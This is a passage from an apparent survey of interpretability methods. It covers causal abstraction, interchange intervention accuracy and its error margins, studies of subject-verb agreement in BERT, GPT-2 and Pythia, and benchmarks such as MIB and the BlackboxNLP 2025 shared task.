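DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits other mappings. Geiger and colleagues consider even a restriction to linear directions too strong, because some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that unrestricted mappings can match any neural network to any algorithm, in which case we learn nothing about the network from a perfect match.

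The toy network shows how this can happen. Consider an odd way to compute "x1 and x2": store whether the inputs differ in V1, store x1 in V2, and answer "true" if V2 is true and V1 is false. The network computes no such comparison. But we can define

V1 = y1 + y2 − 2·y1·y2

V2 = y1

This mapping is reversible except where y1 = 0.5, which no input produces. Each of the four combinations of V1 and V2 corresponds to one real input, so every swap gives the network the activations of a real input, and the IIA is 100 percent. The formula for V1 performs the comparison that we then attribute to the network.

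No rotation can produce this result. With (1,1) as the base, copying V1 from (1,0) or from (0,1) should make the answer "false", so each swap must lower the score by at least 0.080. Copying from (0,0) along one direction lowers the score by the sum of those two amounts, so the answer would also be "false", but the algorithm predicts "true".

Probes have the same weakness, since a sufficiently flexible probe can compute a property that the network itself never computes. Restricting the mapping to rotations helps, but it assumes that networks represent variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without that assumption, nobody has a principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues treat each proposed set of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Transfer tests like those on Alpaca can expose a mapping that fits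 only its training data, but they can't expose one like the example above, which is correct for every input the network has.

### How certain is an IIA?

A large model has too many pairs of inputs to test, so a reported IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error margins for such estimates. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, the true value lies within

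√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps.

That formula isn't valid if researchers check the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, so Asiaee also gives margins that hold at every point during the experiment. In the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 swaps is 9.5 points. A version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in his experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those swaps less weight in the average.

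Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of image classifiers and to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. This confirmed some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods were too small for the data to support.

Every such margin applies to a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and changing the distribution changes what is being estimated. Swapping h1 in the toy network has an IIA of 93.75 percent if all sixteen pairs are equally common. On the correlated data used for INLP, the one failing pair is rarer and the IIA is 96 percent. If we count only the four pairs in which the swap should change the answer, the IIA is 75 percent. All three figures are exact, so a larger sample would not bring them closer together.

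## Do the methods agree when they study the same behaviour?

Most of the experiments so far used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether the methods agree. Subject-verb number agreement allows a closer comparison, because researchers have applied every family of methods to it. An English verb takes the number of its subject, so "the boy with the keys" continues with "opens", not "open". Linguists call a noun such as "keys" an attractor, because a model that followed the nearest noun would choose the wrong verb. A model passes the test if it gives the right form a higher probability than the wrong one.

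*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) used mediation analysis. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used INLP, which deletes a property. Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep, which flips the property instead. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits.

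| Study | Models | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | GPT-2 in five sizes, Transformer-XL, XLNet | single neurons, set to their values after the subject changes number |
| Lasri and colleagues | BERT (12 layers) | the number encoded at the subject or at the hidden verb |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | BERT in six sizes | whether the hidden verb seems to be inside a relative clause |
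| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | features from sparse autoencoders, set to their values after the subject changes number |

### Neurons that respond to the subject's number

Finlayson and colleagues changed the number of the subject, for example from "the athlete" to "the athletes", and measured how the ratio between the two verb forms changed. Let y be the probability of the wrong form divided by the probability of the right one. The total effect is then

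total effect = 1/(y_singular · y_plural) − 1

If a model gives the correct verb form 32 times the probability of the wrong one after both subjects, its total effect is 32 × 32 − 1 = 1,023. When the verb directly followed the subject, the average total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. It fell when a phrase or clause with another noun came between them, but rose when an adverb did, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Larger models did not always have larger effects. The average doesn't measure accuracy well, because a few sentences with very lopsided probabilities can dominate it.

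Finlayson and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each neuron separately and averaged the strongest 5 percent in each layer. This average kept rising towards the top layer when the subject and verb were adjacent. When anything separated them, even one adverb, it peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, one of which works only for adjacent words.

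The choice of token could explain much of this contrast. The study follows the procedure of Vig and colleagues, who changed neurons at the word they had swapped. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they changed neurons at the subject. In "the athlete confuses", GPT-2 predicts the verb from the subject, so top-layer neurons there can affect the prediction directly. When other words follow the subject, GPT-2 predicts the verb from the last of them. Top-layer neurons at the subject then can't affect the prediction, whatever mechanism the model uses, because no attention layer remains to carry their activations to that last word.

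XLNet fits this explanation too. Its effects fell to zero in the top layer for every kind of sentence, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to its training on shuffled word orders. But XLNet computes each prediction at a separate position that stands for the missing word, so it never predicts the verb at the subject's position.

The neurons overlapped more between similar sentence structures than between dissimilar ones. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlap best matched the researchers' own ranking of syntactic similarity in layer 21 of 24. They chose that layer because it fitted best, so the result somewhat overstates the match.

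### How the number gets from the noun to the verb

Lasri and colleagues hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and had BERT choose its form. At every layer, probes could detect whether the subject was singular or plural from BERT's representation of the subject. They could not detect this at the hidden verb's position before the first layer, but could do so almost perfectly by the middle layers.

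Deleting grammatical number from the subject reduced BERT's accuracy in layers up to the eighth and made no difference later. Deleting it from the hidden verb reduced accuracy only after the ninth layer. Number therefore seems to move from the noun to the verb in the first eight layers. This also explains why deleting it from the verb in the middle layers did no harm, even though a probe could detect it there. The noun still held the number, so later layers could copy it to the verb again. A researcher who had tested only the verb might have concluded that BERT doesn't use number in those layers.

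BERT also encodes number in different directions at the noun and at the verb. Deleting the directions that INLP had learned from verbs did no damage at the noun, and vice versa. This control makes it unlikely that INLP was simply harming the activations in general. It also means that "the number direction" in a given layer of BERT is incomplete as a location unless we say at which word.

Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to find how the information gets from the subject to the verb. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Stopping the verb from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 percent, even across many layers. Stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40 percent, with the largest drop from blocking layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words.

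A model also has to select the noun that the verb agrees with. In "the skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one. These directions were unlikely to encode grammatical number, because all the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, where most English verbs have only one form.

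Editing the hidden verb to look as if it were inside the clause raised BERT's probability of error, originally 8 percent, by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest rise in layer 7. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, this second edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points. Edits had no significant effect on sentences without an attractor, as expected from English grammar, and edits along random directions produced no such pattern.

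The effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer. According to Lasri and colleagues, number is still reaching the verb in these layers, among others. A plausible explanation for both results is that BERT uses the clause boundary to select a noun, and that the boundary stops mattering once the noun's number has reached the verb. The two results are not fully independent, since both studies rely on INLP's classifiers, but the experiments that blocked attention gave a similar range of layers without using those classifiers.

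Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to have a partly general representation of being inside a relative clause, with some details specific to each type.

### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues looked for a circuit whose parts people can interpret. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each attention output, MLP output and residual stream in Pythia-70M. An autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

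x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. The search then has four steps:

1. Treat every feature activation and every error term as a node in the network's graph.
2. Run the model on a pair of inputs that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".
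3. For each node, estimate the indirect effect of swapping in its value from the other input. The output measure is log P(are) − log P(is), and integrated gradients supply the estimate, as in EAP-IG.
4. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold, then select the edges between them in the same way.

This is mediation analysis with features as mediators, followed by a circuit search. The error terms make the rewritten model compute exactly what the original does, but they have no interpretation. They accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

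Marks and colleagues tested four kinds of sentence and measured faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. People also rated the features easier to interpret than the neurons. For agreement across a relative clause, the most important features scored 62.3 out of 100 on average, and the most important neurons scored 30.2.

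The comparison favours features in two ways. An error node isn't equivalent to one neuron because it can contain hundreds of dimensions, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector, even in the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that circuits made of neurons can be small too.

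A circuit small enough to read also leaves much unexplained. Marks and colleagues describe in detail a circuit for agreement across a relative clause, which has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because features in earlier layers mostly respond to particular words. Some features in the circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In a second route, features detect the start of the clause, and attention then carries the subject's number to the clause's last word, where the model predicts the verb.

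### One mechanism or two?

These circuits help interpret the two patterns that Finlayson and colleagues found. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase ("the secretaries near the cars") share over 85 percent of their features. Marks and colleagues report less overlap with the circuits for agreement between adjacent words, and regard this as consistent with Finlayson and colleagues' study. But many of the features that detect a noun's number or promote a verb form appear in both kinds of circuit. The long-distance circuits add a step that carries the number past the intervening words.

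The exact amount of overlap is uncertain because the researchers used a threshold twice as high for the adjacent cases, which left fewer features that could overlap. Still, the results suggest shared parts with an additional transport step rather than two separate mechanisms. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also finds that different types of agreement share units.

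The studies disagree more clearly about attention. Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern across attention heads in GPT-2, while Lasri and colleagues and Marks and colleagues both found that attention carries information about grammatical number. The studies used different models, but they probably also measured different things. In the procedure of Vig and colleagues, the mediator is a head's attention weights, which determine how much information it takes from each position. Changing "boy" to "boys" may leave those weights almost the same, because the verb's position has to attend to the subject in either case, but it changes the content that the head copies. If Finlayson and colleagues changed only the weights, they would find little effect even if the head were essential.

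Redundancy could also hide the effect, since blocking attention in a single layer of BERT did almost nothing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out that causal studies have mostly compared constructions token by token, so we know little about how much constructions share attention heads.

Layer numbers are hard to compare across these studies. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way up in BERT, a third of the way up in GPT-2 Medium, and doesn't exist in Pythia-70M. BERT can also use words on both sides of the verb, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia can use only the words before it. The studies still agree on the order of events. Information about the subject's grammatical number starts at the subject, information about clause boundaries helps route it, and it later affects the output from the position where the model predicts the verb.

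### Two methods on the same models

Running several methods on one model removes some of this uncertainty. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* to study how LLMs choose pronouns. For example, a text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the technician's pronoun from the text, repeat the most recent pronoun, or fall back on the stereotype that technicians are men.

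Using Boundless DAS, Trinley and colleagues found a subspace for each of these three mechanisms, then tested each subspace on three sets of examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the IIAs were:

| Mechanism the subspace was trained for | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the technician's pronoun | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Use the stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Repeat the latest pronoun | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

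The retrieval and stereotype subspaces succeed and fail on the same sets, so they seem to overlap, while the repetition subspace is distinct. A separate analysis of attention heads found the same division. Retrieval and stereotype share a route that copies the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and repetition uses one that copies surface forms. The two methods agree about which mechanisms belong together. The exact depth is less clear, since one table in the paper places retrieval in OLMo-2-7B at layer 14 and another places it at layer 8.

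Agreement between circuit methods can also be a weak result. Bleher compared his method with ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on very small networks and found that they agree on the edges that all of them can represent. This agreement does not cover the group effects that his method was designed to find.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark applies many methods to the same models and tasks and scores them the same way. Two early benchmarks, both from 2024, tested how well a method finds a part of an activation that controls the output. *CausalGym* uses linguistic tasks, including number agreement. Each method identifies a direction, and the benchmark measures how much the output changes when the activation's value along that direction is replaced with its value from another input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did better than the other methods, including linear probes. Because DAS trains on these swaps,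 it might also find directions that produce arbitrary outputs. The benchmark therefore includes control tasks with arbitrary answers and lowers a method's score if it also does well on them.

*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. It compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B. A version of DAS trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others performed best. Training for both goals also improved a method that learns a mask to select which parts of the activation to swap.

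*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is the most comprehensive comparison, a benchmark with separate tracks for circuits and causal variables. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Its five models range from a small network with a known, built-in circuit to Llama-3.1-8B. It doesn't include number agreement.

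In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of several sizes, or importance scores from which the benchmark can build them. The main measure is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if even its small circuits preserve the behaviour. A second measure penalises any distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so the two results can differ for a circuit that outperforms the full model. Attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and methods that learn a mask did best.

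In the causal variable track, a method rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates and selects the coordinates that hold a variable from a hypothesised algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the variable could be the position of the correct option in the list. Methods are scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

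That last result is compatible with the findings on number agreement. Marks and colleagues asked how many units they needed to preserve a behaviour and whether people could understand those units, while Mueller and colleagues asked whether a selection of units holds one specified variable. A feature can be easy to interpret without matching a variable chosen in advance. An autoencoder's errors also matter more in Mueller and colleagues' test if part of the variable lies in what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

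### Does the scoring favour DAS?

DAS has an advantage on the causal variable track because it trains on interchange interventions, which the track also uses to score methods. Probes and sparse autoencoders are trained for other objectives. The toy network shows how large this advantage can be. We can compare two directions for x1 on the correlated data from the section on null-space projection. One is y1, which always equals x1. The other runs from the average activation for x1 = 0 to the average for x1 = 1, and is the direction that mean projection deletes.

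| Direction | IIA for x1, all 16 pairs | What a linear classifier learns about x1 after we delete the direction |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 100% | predicts it with 80% accuracy, from y2 |
| Between the averages | 75% | nothing |

Swapping nothing would also give an IIA of 75 percent, so the second direction would count as useless on an interchange benchmark, but it would score better than y1 on a benchmark for linear erasure. Each direction does best on the kind of test it was designed for, and neither ranking shows which method is better in general.

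This weakens some of the conclusions from MIB more than others. The success of DAS on new inputs shows that we can control the variable through certain directions, but not that the model ordinarily uses those directions, or that probes and autoencoders are worse at their own tasks. The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer, because MIB used the same method to learn which units to swap for both. The problem is also milder in the circuit track. Methods that learn masks train on something close to faithfulness, but attribution methods do well there without such training.

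### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of an interpretability workshop later invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad et al., 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams in the circuit track and two from one team in the causal variable track. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

The gains in the circuit track came partly from combining methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores that different methods give each edge, for example by taking their average, minimum or maximum. The improvement suggests that the methods make different errors, because combining them would help little if they made the same ones. The entries also included the path-based method of Brunello and colleagues. According to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: IPE* (2025), it ranked near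 the top on GPT-2 small when it replaced paths with values from a counterfactual input, and did less well when it ablated them. On a Qwen model, the choice between replacement and ablation made no significant difference.

In the causal variable track, the gains came from low-dimensional and non-linear ways of rewriting the activations. The non-linear gains are harder to interpret because of Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted mappings.
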